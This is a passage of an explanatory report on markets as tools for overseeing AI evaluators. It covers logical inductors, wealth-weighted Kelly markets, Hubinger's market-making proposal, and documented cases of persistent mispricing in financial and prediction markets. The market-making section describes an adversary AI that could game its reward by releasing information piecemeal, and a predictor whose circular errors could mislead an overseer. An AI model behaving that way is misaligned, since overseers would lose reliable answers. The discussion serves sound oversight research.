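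Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which every mathematical statement has a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the prices change every day. The traders are all the strategies that can be carried out by a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that produces such prices, and they call any set of prices that meets the criterion a logical inductor.

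Prices that meet the criterion must become coherent in the limit. Suppose A implies B, but the price of A stays at 60 cents forever and the price of B at 50. Once somebody has proved the implication, a trader can sell a ticket on A and buy one on B every day, gaining 10 cents each time with no risk, because B pays whenever A does. These profits would grow without bound, which the criterion forbids, so the gap has to close.

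The argument also covers patterns across many questions. Suppose a program takes a number and returns a single answer, and for each number the market has tickets on "the answer is 0" and "the answer is 1", which can't both be true. A trader who sells both tickets whenever their prices add up to $1.20 or more would make at least 20 cents each time, so prices can be that wrong only a finite number of times. Prices come to reflect the pattern even if nobody has had time to run the program. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes the general point that if an efficient method can find a pattern in logic and prices don't come to reflect it, a clever trader can use the pattern to exploit the market.

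But "a finite number of times" could mean ten or ten trillion. The criterion keeps each trader's profit below some finite bound, but that bound can be arbitrarily large. If A and B stay 10 cents apart for a thousand days and then come together, the trader has made $100, which the criterion allows. It would also allow a billion days. Because the theorem only covers what happens eventually, it can't assure an overseer of a coherent answer by a given deadline.

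Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and acknowledge its "poor convergence bounds". The algorithm also has to withstand every efficient trading strategy, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a real market has only a limited number of AI agents looking for contradictions.

### When money moves to the accurate traders

Over many questions, a market can also improve by giving its more accurate traders more influence. This happens most clearly among Kelly bettors, who choose their stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. When Kelly bettors trade with one another, the price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. After the answer comes out, each trader's wealth changes by a factor of

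(the trader's probability for what happened) / (the market price of what happened)

Bayes' rule changes the weight of a hypothesis in exactly the same way. Cotton credits Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) with finding that a market of Kelly bettors performs Bayesian model averaging, with wealth as the weights.

Suppose two evaluators have $50 each and face a series of similar questions. One always gives "yes" a probability of 80%, the other always gives it 40%, and 80% of the answers are yes. The first price is 60%. If the first answer is yes, the accurate evaluator's wealth rises to $50 × 0.8/0.6, or $66.67, and the other's falls to $33.33. The next price is about 67%. After ten questions with eight yes answers, the accurate evaluator has about 97% of the money and the price is close to 79%.

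If two traders start with equal wealth, the price's total logarithmic score never falls more than ln 2 (about 0.69) behind the better trader's, however many questions they answer and even if nobody knows in advance which trader is better. But if every trader gives the same wrong probability, the price equals that probability and no money changes hands.

In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that markets favour accurate traders when they are complete, meaning that people can bet on everything that might happen. Among equally patient traders in such markets, those with less accurate beliefs end up with a vanishing share of the wealth, whatever their attitude to risk. In incomplete markets, mistaken traders can survive and even dominate the market. For example, someone who overestimates the return on an investment may save more than others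 and so grow richer despite investing badly. An arbitrageur who would profit in the long run can also fail before then if investors withdraw their money.

Money moves in this way only when questions resolve. If nobody ever learns the answer to the first question, both evaluators keep their $50 and the price stays at 60%. Many oversight questions are like this, such as whether a research agent's conclusions are sound or its plan was safe. A designer could let agents build up wealth on questions with known answers and use it to trade on the others. This would make prices on the uncheckable questions more reliable only if accuracy on checkable questions carries over to them.

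Contradictions are easier to deal with than inaccuracy here, because the profit from exploiting one doesn't depend on the answer. In the basketball example, a bet against Duke and a bet against Cornell together pay at least $1 however the tournament goes. The market maker could buy back such a pair for $1 immediately, so the trader wouldn't have to wait for a result. A market on questions that never resolve can therefore reward agents for making its prices coherent, but it has no comparable way to reward them for accuracy.

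### Predicting where a human's opinion will settle

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed settling the bets with a person's opinion in place of the missing answers. One AI model, the predictor, estimates what the person will think at the end. Another, the adversary, looks for an argument that would move the person's opinion as far as possible from that estimate. These steps repeat until the estimate stops changing. After training, the developers keep only the predictor.

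Suppose the question is whether a drug is safe, and the predictor estimates that the person will say 70%. The adversary finds a report of side effects that would lower the person's answer to 30%, so the predictor learns to allow for that report. The adversary then finds that the patients in the report were also taking another drug, which raises the answer to 60%. If no further argument would change that answer, 60% is the predictor's final estimate. Hubinger compares this estimate to a price in a market where traders can influence the event they bet on. A stable price suggests that no remaining move would change the outcome much.

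The adversary has to be myopic, meaning it cares only about its reward for the current step. Otherwise it could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces. Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage because he expects that developers could check for this kind of myopia more easily than for the weaker kind that debate requires.

A more basic objection is that the procedure may settle on a false answer. Hubinger accepts that this can happen if the person finds false arguments more convincing than true ones, but he hopes that cross-examining the adversary will reduce the danger. The procedure also doesn't make the person's opinions coherent. If someone would end up assigning 60% probability to each of two incompatible explanations, the predictor does best by estimating 60% for both. If the person can always be talked into a different answer, the estimate may never settle.

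Commenters on the proposal also doubted that it could handle questions as large as debate can. Suppose the person can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. Debaters can keep halving the list, as in the debate about counting primes, but the adversary would have to take the person through the entire list. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own estimates for the two halves. If those estimates are right, the person only has to add them.

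This reply is dangerous because the predictor's errors can support one another. In a commenter's example, the adversary justifies "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's estimate that 2 + 5 = 8, and justifies "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its estimate that 8 − 5 = 2. The two claims are consistent with each other, but both are false. Anyone would notice the errors in sums this small, but a person might not be able to check longer ones. In a debate, the opponent could point out the circular reasoning, at least if the circle was short enough to fit into the debate.

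### Whether an unexploitable agent needs a utility function

Writers on AI safety have used arguments about exploitation to support a much broader claim, that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Such a system would give every outcome a number and choose the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. These writers argue that theorems show any other kind of agent will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards.

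The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit a utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but doesn't mention exploitation. Dutch book theorems concern exploitation, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Money-pump arguments cover preferences, but they rely on further assumptions that an agent might not satisfy.

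Thornley focuses on the axiom of completeness, which says that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. This isn't indifference, because if the egg and the album were exactly equal in value, the extra dollar would make the person prefer the egg. Such a person might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer.

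The person can avoid this loss by never choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump of this kind without ever requiring it to act against its preferences. The agent then can't be exploited in this way, even though no utility function describes its preferences. But the policy requires memory, and an AI evaluator that handles each comparison in a separate session has no record of what it turned down before.

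John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, points out that a market of traders can be impossible to exploit and still have no single utility function. Suppose a market has two traders, Alice and Bob. Alice refuses a deal in which she would lose one pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. Bob refuses a deal in which he would lose two mushrooms and Alice would gain three peppers. Nobody can drain the market's resources this way, because each trader blocks any deal that makes them worse off. But the two deals together would have given Alice two more peppers and left Bob no worse off, so the market has passed up a sure gain. Which deals a market accepts can also depend on how its wealth is divided among the traders.

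The reply to Wentworth is that clever traders would accept both deals and share the proceeds. If Alice hands Bob one pepper, each ends up one pepper richer. Evaluators that can trade only with an automated market maker cannot directly make such a transfer. Wentworth now accepts the reply for highly intelligent traders, but is unsure how far it applies to weaker ones.

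## Mispricing that lasted in financial markets

Professional traders usually remove contradictions between prices quickly. In a few well-documented cases, however, two prices contradicted each other for months or years, even though experts could see the contradiction and wanted to profit from it. These cases are easier to judge than most claims of mispricing because the two securities carried a right to the same money. A large difference between their prices needs an explanation, even if people disagree about what the company is worth.

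### Royal Dutch and Shell

In 1907 a Dutch company, Royal Dutch, and a British one, Shell, agreed to combine their businesses and split the cash flows 60:40, while each kept its own shares. Royal Dutch as a whole should therefore have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell. De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009), in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*, found that between 1980 and 2002 the relative price was wrong by 10% on average. At the extremes, Royal Dutch was 30% too cheap relative to Shell and 22% too expensive. (They measure gaps in logarithms, which makes these figures −36% and +20%. The other gaps between such twins below use their measure.)

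Local investors' moods seem to have caused much of the difference. Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, found that a twin's relative price tends to rise when the market where it trades most heavily rises. Of the other explanations they tested, only differences in investors' taxes could account for some of the facts. Time zones and currencies don't explain the gaps, because De Jong and colleagues found almost the same gaps in New York, where both twins' shares traded in dollars during the same hours.

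A trader could buy the cheaper share and short the more expensive one, but couldn't exchange one for the other, and no date existed on which the prices had to meet. De Jong and colleagues simulated this trade for all 12 pairs of companies with such an arrangement. The simulated trader opened a position when the gap reached 10%, closed it when the gap fell to 5%, and paid realistic trading costs. The results depended heavily on how long the trader could wait:

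| Longest holding period | Positions | Positions that lost money | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 288 | 140 | 0.43% |
| 3 months | 184 | 57 | 1.06% |
| 1 year | 127 | 11 | 1.18% |
| No limit | 112 | 0 | 1.24% |

A trader with unlimited patience never lost, but one position took about five years to pay off, and in ten of the 112 positions the broker demanded more money before they paid off. Unilever, another Anglo-Dutch pair, had a gap of 10% in January 1980, which widened to 39% in August 1981 and didn't fall below 5% until May 1983. The limit in De Long and colleagues' model fits this record best. In that model, traders with short horizons fear that a mispricing will grow.

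Royal Dutch and Shell ended the gap between their shares by merging them into one, a step they announced in October 2004 and completed in July 2005. Six other pairs had already done the same, and most of their gaps nearly vanished within two days of the announcement, well before the shares merged. The gap at the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia fell from 9.2% to 0.1% in a single day. *An Event Study of Announcements of DLC Unifications* (2003) points out that companies typically chose the market that valued them more highly for their single listing, so their managers were carrying out a kind of arbitrage unavailable to outside traders, who could not turn the two claims into one.

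### 3Com and Palm

On March 2, 2000, the network-equipment company 3Com sold the public about 5% of Palm, its hand-held computer subsidiary. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders by the end of the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. As Lamont and Thaler (2003) explain in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, a 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so 3Com should have closed at $145 or more, but it closed at $81.81. At these prices, the rest of 3Com was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion in total, even though that business was profitable and had more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

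The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* discussed the contradiction the next day, but it lasted 47 trading days. It ended in May, when 3Com announced the tax authorities' approval of the plan and set a date for handing over the shares.

Lamont and Thaler blame the mispricing on the difficulty of selling Palm short. Few Palm shares were on the market, and many belonged to individuals, whose shares are less likely than institutions' to be lent to short sellers. Short sales amounted to 19% of the tradable shares at the first count in March, 45% a month later and 148% in July. The figure can exceed 100% because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. The gap narrowed as more shares became available to short.

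Option prices show how expensive it was to bet against Palm. A trader can imitate a short sale by buying the right to sell a share at a fixed price and selling the right to buy it at that same price. In mid-March, such a deal running to November was equivalent to selling Palm for about $39, when the share cost $55. The cost of placing the bet therefore took up most of its apparent profit. Lamont made money by trading during a few weeks when some profit remained, but he and Thaler suspect that these opportunities were small.

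In *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) argue that Palm shares on the market and Palm shares held by 3Com were different assets, and that nobody made a mistake in pricing them. Owners of the traded shares could lend them to short sellers, who paid about 25% a year in April and about 50% after May 9, but 3Com couldn't lend the shares it held. In their example, a Palm share costs $100, of which $28 is the value of a year's lending fees, so a share locked inside 3Com for that year is worth $72. 3Com could also have cancelled the spinoff. After adjusting for both factors, they find that the rest of 3Com always had a positive value.

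Lamont and Thaler had anticipated part of this argument. However often people lend and resell a share, somebody ends up holding it without lending it. At the peak, investors held $2.5 billion of Palm shares without lending them, and so earned no fees. Cherkes and colleagues call this the one remaining puzzle, and suggest that these investors may have doubted that 3Com would ever hand over its Palm shares. That doubt would explain why they avoided 3Com shares, but not why they paid full price for Palm shares. They could have used options to get the same stake in Palm until November for 23% less, whatever 3Com did. At least some buyers therefore seem to have overpaid, as Lamont and Thaler believe, although both sides agree that arbitrageurs could not easily profit from the prices.

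### Closed-end funds

A closed-end fund owns a portfolio of securities and issues a fixed number of its own shares, which investors can sell to each other but normally can't redeem for their part of the portfolio. The fund's price often differs from the value of its portfolio. Lee, Shleifer and Thaler (1991) described a typical pattern. A new fund sells for almost 10% more than its portfolio is worth, and within 120 days the average fund sells for over 10% less. The discount then fluctuates for as long as the fund exists, and shrinks if the fund liquidates or lets investors redeem their shares.

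Someone who buys the fund and shorts its portfolio faces the same problem as with Royal Dutch and Shell, because the discount can widen and doesn't have to close by any set date. But the contradiction is less clear here, because fees, taxes and holdings that are hard to value can justify a discount. Suppose a fund pays its shareholders 4% of its assets each year and its managers 0.5%, forever. The managers then receive a ninth of everything the portfolio pays out, so a discount of 11% would be correct if they add no value. Fees can't explain why people pay a premium for new funds, though, or why discounts move so much when the fee is steady.

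### Covered interest parity since 2008

An investor can lend dollars for three months, or change them into yen, lend the yen for three months, and agree today on the rate for changing the yen back. If nobody defaults, both methods turn dollars today into a known number of dollars in three months, so they should earn the same return. This rule is called covered interest parity.

*Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity* (Du, Tepper and Verdelhan, 2018) reports that the rule held almost exactly before the 2008 financial crisis. Between 2010 and 2016, the gap across ten major currencies averaged 24 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year for three-month loans and 27 for five-year loans. The gap for five-year yen loans was close to 90 basis points at the end of 2015.

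A gap of 24 basis points on $100 million earns only $60,000 in three months, but the market is one of the world's largest, and a trader who can hold the position to the end takes almost no risk. Du and colleagues found gaps even in secured loans and in bonds guaranteed by the German government, so fear of default can't fully explain them. Some of the trades last only a week or a day, so models based on long waits fit them poorly.

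The likely obstacle is the cost of using a bank's balance sheet. Suppose a rule makes a bank fund $3 of every $100 of assets with shareholders' money, however safe the assets are, and shareholders expect to earn ten percentage points more than the bank's lenders. Holding $100 in this trade then costs an extra 30 cents a year, or 30 basis points, which is more than the average gap.

Du and colleagues were able to test the explanation because banks report their balance sheets at the end of each quarter. A one-week contract appears in the quarterly report only if the bank signs it in the last week of the quarter. The one-week gap jumps exactly one week before the quarter ends, and the one-month gap jumps exactly one month before. A three-month contract always runs across a reporting date, and its gap has no such jump.

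*A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations* (Shin, 2026) finds that these gaps still persist in government bonds, in data up to June 2025. Three public measures (financial conditions, the strength of the dollar and the difference between long and short US interest rates) account for 64% of the variation over time within each currency and maturity. Shin presents this as a benchmark for other explanations, not as proof of a cause. *CIP violations as functional components of the dynamic cross-currency basis curve* (Borner and Sorg, 2026) reports that covered interest parity between the dollar and the Swiss franc also still fails persistently. Borner and Sorg find that the distortions around reporting dates have weakened since 2022, which they consider consistent with recent changes in regulation.

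### Funds that ran out of money and funds that joined in

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included the Nobel laureates Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, bet that many small price gaps would close. By early 1998 it had borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own, so a 1% loss on its positions would cost it about a quarter of its capital. When Russia defaulted in August 1998, investors rushed into the safest and most easily traded assets. Many of the gaps widened at once, and the fund lost 44% of its capital that month. In September, at the urging of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion and took control. They later sold the positions at a small profit.

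One of its bets was on Royal Dutch and Shell. Roger Lowenstein's history of the fund, *When Genius Failed* (2000), puts the position at $2.3 billion, half in Shell shares and half in a short sale of Royal Dutch. The fund opened the position in 1997, when Royal Dutch was 8% to 10% too expensive relative to Shell, and had to close it when the gap was about 22%. A widening from 9% to 22% costs roughly $140 million on this position. The fund was right that the two prices were inconsistent, but the gap didn't close until nearly seven years after the fund had run out of money.

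The same thing happened on a larger scale in the next crisis. Franzoni's lecture notes summarise his study with Ben-David and Moussawi (2012), which found that hedge funds cut their holdings of US stocks by 12% in the sell-off of late 2007 and by 31% in the one of late 2008. Withdrawals by investors and pressure from lenders accounted for 78% of the selling. Mutual funds, which borrow much less, barely sold.

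During the technology bubble, some hedge funds bought overpriced stocks instead of betting against them. Technology stocks that were already expensive relative to the companies' sales rose about fourfold before collapsing in 2000. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) found that, at least until the peak in March 2000, these stocks made up a larger share of hedge funds' stock holdings than of the overall market. The data come from filings that list only the shares a fund owns, so short sales could have offset some of the purchases. But Brunnermeier and Nagel found no sign that funds were increasing their bets against technology.

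Franzoni uses two funds from that study to show why. Tiger refused to join the rush into technology stocks and held none by June 1999. Its returns fell behind, its investors withdrew their money, and it closed in March 2000, just as the bubble burst. Soros's fund bought technology stocks aggressively after June 1999 and attracted new money. Tiger's case matches Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which arbitrageurs can lose their investors' money to withdrawals even when they are right about the mispricing.

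Soros's purchases fit Abreu and Brunnermeier's account of traders who hold an overpriced asset because they expect others to keep buying. Holding technology stocks doesn't prove that a fund knew they were overpriced, since its managers may have been as optimistic as everyone else. But Brunnermeier and Nagel also found that hedge funds tended to cut their holdings of individual stocks before the prices fell, which optimists probably wouldn't have done.

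### How unusual these cases are

Writers chose the famous cases because they were extreme. According to a summary of Lamont and Thaler's work by Chicago Booth, the business school where both taught, identical assets rarely trade at different prices. Ordinary shares listed in two countries, which investors can convert into each other, typically stay within 1% of parity. Lamont and Thaler also checked whether option prices were generally as inconsistent with share prices as Palm's were. For 28 other companies with newly listed options, the average difference was 3% and the largest was 8%.

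Lamont and Thaler looked for every recent case like Palm's, in which a parent company sold part of a subsidiary and promised to hand over the rest. Among 18 such sales between 1996 and 2000, six gave the rest of the parent a clearly negative value. A third may overstate how common mispricing is, because all six involved technology companies during the boom, and companies may prefer to sell part of a subsidiary when it is overpriced. Lamont and Thaler note that it could also be an underestimate. A negative value proves a contradiction, but if the rest of a company is worth $20 a share and the market puts it at $2, nobody can prove that the price is wrong.

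Some apparent contradictions are also riskier to trade on than they seem. Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford (2002) studied 82 cases between 1985 and 2000 in which a parent company was worth less than its stake in a subsidiary. Franzoni reports that in about 30% the prices never converged, for example because another company took over the parent. When they did converge, it took between 1 and 2,796 days.

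De Jong and colleagues studied all 12 pairs of companies like Royal Dutch and Shell that had existed for at least a year, so their evidence doesn't depend on picking the worst example. Every pair had a gap of more than 15% at some point. Large contradictions were therefore normal when investors couldn't convert the shares, though they were rare when conversion was possible.

Patterns in stock returns often weaken once people know about them. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff examined 97 variables that earlier studies had used to predict which stocks would do better. The returns from trading on them were 26% lower in the years after the original data ended, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that earned 10% a year in the original study would earn about 7.4% in later data and 4.2% after publication. The first drop may have happened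 because the patterns were partly luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the rest to investors who read the research and traded on it.

More than two fifths of the original return remained after publication, and more of it remained in stocks that are risky or expensive to trade. Publicity helps when nobody has noticed an error. It did little to correct the prices of 3Com and Palm, because traders still couldn't borrow enough shares after newspapers had explained the error.

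### Which limit was responsible

Visible contradictions can persist even among well-paid experts who are looking for them, but researchers can't easily tell which limit sustains a particular one, because several can produce the same gap. A trader might have avoided betting on the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell for fear of a long wait, a broker's demand for more collateral, or a wider gap the next month. To separate these causes, researchers need one obstacle to change while the others stay the same. They can arrange this with AI traders by changing only the budget or the payment date, but in financial markets they have to find an event that comes close.

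The quarter-end test of covered interest parity is the most convincing, because the calendar determines which contracts appear in a bank's report. But it identifies the cause of only the quarter-end jumps, not the whole gap. A measure of what it costs banks to expand their balance sheets accounted for only about a third of the gaps that Du and colleagues studied.

The merger announcements by dual-listed companies are weaker evidence. They gave traders a date for the gap to close, which supports the view that uncertainty about the wait had kept traders away. But holders of either share would receive the same new security, so investors who had preferred one of the two had little reason left to pay extra for it. The companies also chose the timing, and four of the six said the gap was one of their reasons for merging.

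The timing suggests that the contradiction between the prices of 3Com and Palm had more than one cause. The supply of Palm shares for short sellers grew gradually from March to July, but the contradiction ended in May, on the news that the handover would go ahead. Borrowing Palm shares was still expensive then, and Cherkes and colleagues found that the cost rose further. Doubts about the handover must therefore have mattered too.

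Withdrawals from mutual funds offer another test because they force managers to sell shares for reasons that may have nothing to do with the companies. Gromb and Vayanos describe a study by Coval and Stafford (2007) of the stocks under the most pressure from such sales. Over two quarters, these stocks returned 7.9% less than their risk would predict, then gained 6.1% over the following year. If investors had left the funds because the managers had picked bad companies, the prices should have stayed low. The recovery suggests that the forced sales had pushed prices too far, and that traders with money to invest took more than a year to correct them.

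## Inconsistent prices in prediction markets

Prediction markets are the closest real counterpart to a panel of AI forecasters. Their prices serve as probabilities, and many of the events they cover are logically linked. For example, a candidate can't win an election by five points without winning it. Researchers can therefore check whether the prices contradict one another.

Much of the evidence comes from Polymarket, a platform where traders pay in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Traders' buy and sell orders set its prices, not a scoring rule. Polymarket will always sell a pair of tickets on an outcome for $1, a "yes" ticket that pays if it happens and a "no" ticket that pays if it doesn't, and will buy such a pair back for $1. An election with three candidates has three of these pairs, each with its own list of orders, so only the traders can make the three "yes" prices add up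 to $1.

### Contradictions on Polymarket

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for contradictions in markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. They distinguish two types of arbitrage. The first, market rebalancing arbitrage, exploits prices within one market. A trader buys every yes-ticket if the yes-prices add up to less than $1, and every no-ticket if they add up to more. For example, when the yes-tickets on three candidates cost 50, 35 and 25 cents, the no-tickets cost 50, 65 and 75 cents. The three no-tickets together cost $1.90 and pay $2, because two of the candidates must lose.

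Combinatorial arbitrage exploits two markets whose answers are linked. Suppose traders can bet on which party will win a state in one market, and on the margin of victory in another. A bet on a Republican win costs 45 cents in the first market, and bets on every possible Democratic margin cost a total of 50 cents in the second. A trader who buys all these bets for 95 cents is certain to collect $1.

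Contradictions within a market are easy to find because Polymarket lists the outcomes together. To find links between markets, Saguillo and colleagues compared markets on the same topic with the same end date. The 305 political markets that ended on the day of the 2024 US election made 46,360 pairs. An AI model listed the combinations of answers that could occur in each pair and classified 1,576 pairs as linked. A program then looked for links strong enough for arbitrage and kept 374 pairs, but a manual check confirmed only 13. Many of the rejected pairs were only loosely related, such as the winner of a swing state and the winner of the presidency. In some, the model had confused the popular vote with the electoral college.

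Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices. Roughly $10.6 million came from buying or selling both tickets on a single outcome, and $29.0 million from combining different outcomes of one market. Traders made only about $95,000 from linked markets, partly because the search found few linked pairs. The opportunities in those pairs were also less profitable and mostly arose when little money was in the market.

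Profit on this scale means that traders find contradictory prices and remove them by trading on them, and that new contradictions keep appearing. The most successful account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, and the top ten accounts made about a fifth of the total profit. Traders on Polymarket therefore correct prices continuously, and automated traders apparently do much of this.

The $40 million estimate may be too high because Saguillo and colleagues counted all of an account's purchases within about an hour as one opportunity. Suppose a trader buys a yes-ticket for 40 cents, good news arrives, and half an hour later the trader locks in the gain by buying a no-ticket for 45 cents. The method counts this as arbitrage, although the two prices were never available at the same time.

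In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) used stricter rules and found only $1.12 million of profit from combining different outcomes, even though their data ran to the end of 2025. They counted just two strategies, so their figure may be too low.

One of these strategies uses a swap that Polymarket offers. In a race between A, B and C, no-tickets on A and B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. A dollar plus a yes-ticket on C pays the same. Polymarket lets traders swap the two no-tickets for the dollar and the yes-ticket immediately, but doesn't offer the reverse swap. Strategies that used the swap earned $1,086,000, while buying a complete set of tickets and waiting for the result earned $32,000.

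Gebele and colleagues also examined order books from April and May 2026. Contradictions that traders could exploit with the swap were much rarer than those in the opposite direction. They also seem to have ended sooner, though data on duration are limited. The payoffs are equally certain in both directions, so the difference is probably because traders dislike tying up money until the result, which only the opposite direction requires. Similarly, large gaps between the share prices of twin companies lasted only when investors couldn't convert one company's shares into the other's.

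About 97% of the profit came from strategies that used the swap, yet contradictions were less common where the swap was available. Profits are therefore a poor measure of how much incoherence remains.

### Seconds within a market, minutes between markets

In a UCLA master's thesis, *An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets*, Yang (2026) measured how long contradictory prices last. Yang collected 75 million snapshots of the orders in 3,042 markets on professional basketball games in February and early March 2026. Yang found only seven cases where prices within a single market contradicted each other before or during a game. The median contradiction lasted 3.6 seconds and the longest 11 seconds. These durations are approximate because Yang could check each market only once every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, and would have missed shorter contradictions.

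Yang also compared markets on the winner of a game with markets on the margin. Suppose Cleveland is playing Orlando. One ticket pays $1 if Cleveland wins, and another pays $1 unless Cleveland wins by two points or more. At least one of them must pay, so together they should cost at least $1. In 170 games, Yang found 290 occasions when a pair like this cost less. The median occasion lasted 16 seconds and the longest 13 minutes.

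Traders could earn little from these contradictions. The typical return was about 1%, and in 77% of cases so few tickets were for sale at the inconsistent prices that a trader couldn't invest $100. A trader who put up to $100 into every contradiction would have made $560 in the month. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) treats this shortage of tickets as an example of the limits to arbitrage that Shleifer and Vishny described. The comparison is loose, because Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs are limited by how much money they have. Here the limit is the number of mispriced tickets, so a small purchase is enough to remove a contradiction.

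Contradictions between markets may last longer because traders have to know how the two questions are related. Another possible reason is that the markets on margins attract far less trading, with an average of $53,000 each compared with $1.4 million for markets on the winner. Yang's data can't separate the two explanations.

Yang found seven contradictions in 3,042 markets, far fewer than Saguillo and colleagues, who found that 7,051 of 17,218 outcomes had inconsistent yes- and no-prices at least once. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. Yang looked at orders that were open at the time, whereas Saguillo and colleagues worked out prices from completed trades and, when a ticket hadn't traded recently, used its last price for up to two and a half hours. Some of their contradictions may therefore compare a new price with an old one at which nobody would still sell. The studies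 also cover different subjects and years, so the comparison doesn't prove that Polymarket became more coherent.

### The same question on two platforms

Contradictions between platforms can last for weeks. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, collected 102,275 non-sports events from ten platforms. About 6% had an equivalent or logically linked event on another platform. Even in the most actively traded cases, prices typically stayed 2% to 4% away from consistency after trading costs. For many pairs of equivalent markets, traders could have made a sure profit almost the whole time both were open, usually because one platform kept pricing the event higher than the other.

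In a simulation that started in 2022, a trader always chose the equivalent pair with the highest annual return and held it until it resolved. After 15 trades in 800 days, the trader had about 13 times the original money, an average gain of roughly 19% per trade. The strategy therefore depended on gaps far larger than the typical one, and it is unclear from the simulation how much money could have earned such returns.

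Gebele and Matthes blame two obstacles, one of which is that nobody can certify that two questions are the same. Each platform words its own questions and decides who settles them and when. Kalshi, a US platform, uses readings from Central Park to settle its market on New York's highest temperature, while Polymarket uses readings from LaGuardia Airport, where the temperature is often different. Both the matching program and the person checking its work wrongly classified these as the same question.

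The platforms even settled the 2024 presidential election differently. Polymarket went by news organisations' calls of the result, and Kalshi by who was inaugurated. Before the call, the gap between their prices for a Trump victory averaged about 3 cents and at times reached 7. Suppose a trader paid 97 cents in total for a yes-ticket on Polymarket and a no-ticket on Kalshi. Normally exactly one would pay $1. But if the news organisations had called the race for Trump's opponent and Trump had taken office anyway, neither ticket would have paid. This was very unlikely, but a 3% chance of it would have cancelled the expected profit.

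The other obstacle is that traders have to hold both tickets until the questions resolve, because neither platform accepts the other's tickets. A profit of 3 cents on 97 cents is 13% a year if the result comes in three months, but only 1.5% a year if it takes two years, which may be less than a savings account pays.

These obstacles better explain why price gaps persist than why they open. Kalshi mainly serves Americans, while Polymarket operated under different legal restrictions, so their traders only partly overlapped. Gebele and Matthes argue that the gaps don't come from disagreement, since both groups had the same news. But people can draw different conclusions from the same news, as the local investors in Royal Dutch and Shell seem to have done.

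The problem of identifying equivalent questions also arises with AI evaluators. Suppose an evaluator gives a 90% chance that a program is safe to run and a 20% chance that it contains a security flaw. These add up to 110%, which would be incoherent if the two questions were opposites, but a program may be safe to run despite containing a flaw that no attacker can reach. The designer has to decide whether the questions are opposites before correcting the answers.

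AI models can do much of this matching. Gebele and Matthes used them to compare the settlement rules of likely pairs, and the models wrongly matched fewer than 2% of the unrelated pairs. But most questions put to AI evaluators have no written settlement rules to compare.

### Planted errors that lasted for weeks

Traders cannot make a sure profit by correcting a price that is wrong but consistent with other prices. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) tested how well traders correct such errors in 817 markets on Manifold, where people traded play money that they could convert into charitable donations. For each market, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly chose whether to bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five, or leave it alone. The bets were not based on any information about the outcomes, so other traders had good reason to reverse them.

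Right after the bets, the markets with raised prices were ten points above those with lowered prices, after adjusting for pre-existing differences. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, then more slowly to 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

The rewards for correcting these errors were very small. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market in which the bet would have cost more than $2 in donations. In a market that started at 50%, undoing a $2 bet would have earned another trader about ten cents on average.

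Higher stakes didn't eliminate the effect. When Manifold introduced a currency that users could redeem for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets, with shocks of four points and an average bet of about $16. The prices they had raised remained above those they had lowered on each of the six days with complete data. The errors seemed to shrink faster than in the main experiment, but the difference was small when they compared only markets with recent trading.

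Traders may also have mistaken the planted errors for information. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders adjust their beliefs toward the market price. The more they trust the price, the more of the error survives, and if they trust it completely, they correct none of the error.

An independent forecast should make traders less dependent on the price, and the results are consistent with this. When the same question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, traders reversed 47% of the shock within a week, compared with 23% for other questions. This difference was only weakly significant, and questions on both sites may differ from the rest in other ways. Markets with at least the median number of traders also corrected faster, reversing 33% of the shock within a week, compared with 17% for markets with fewer traders.

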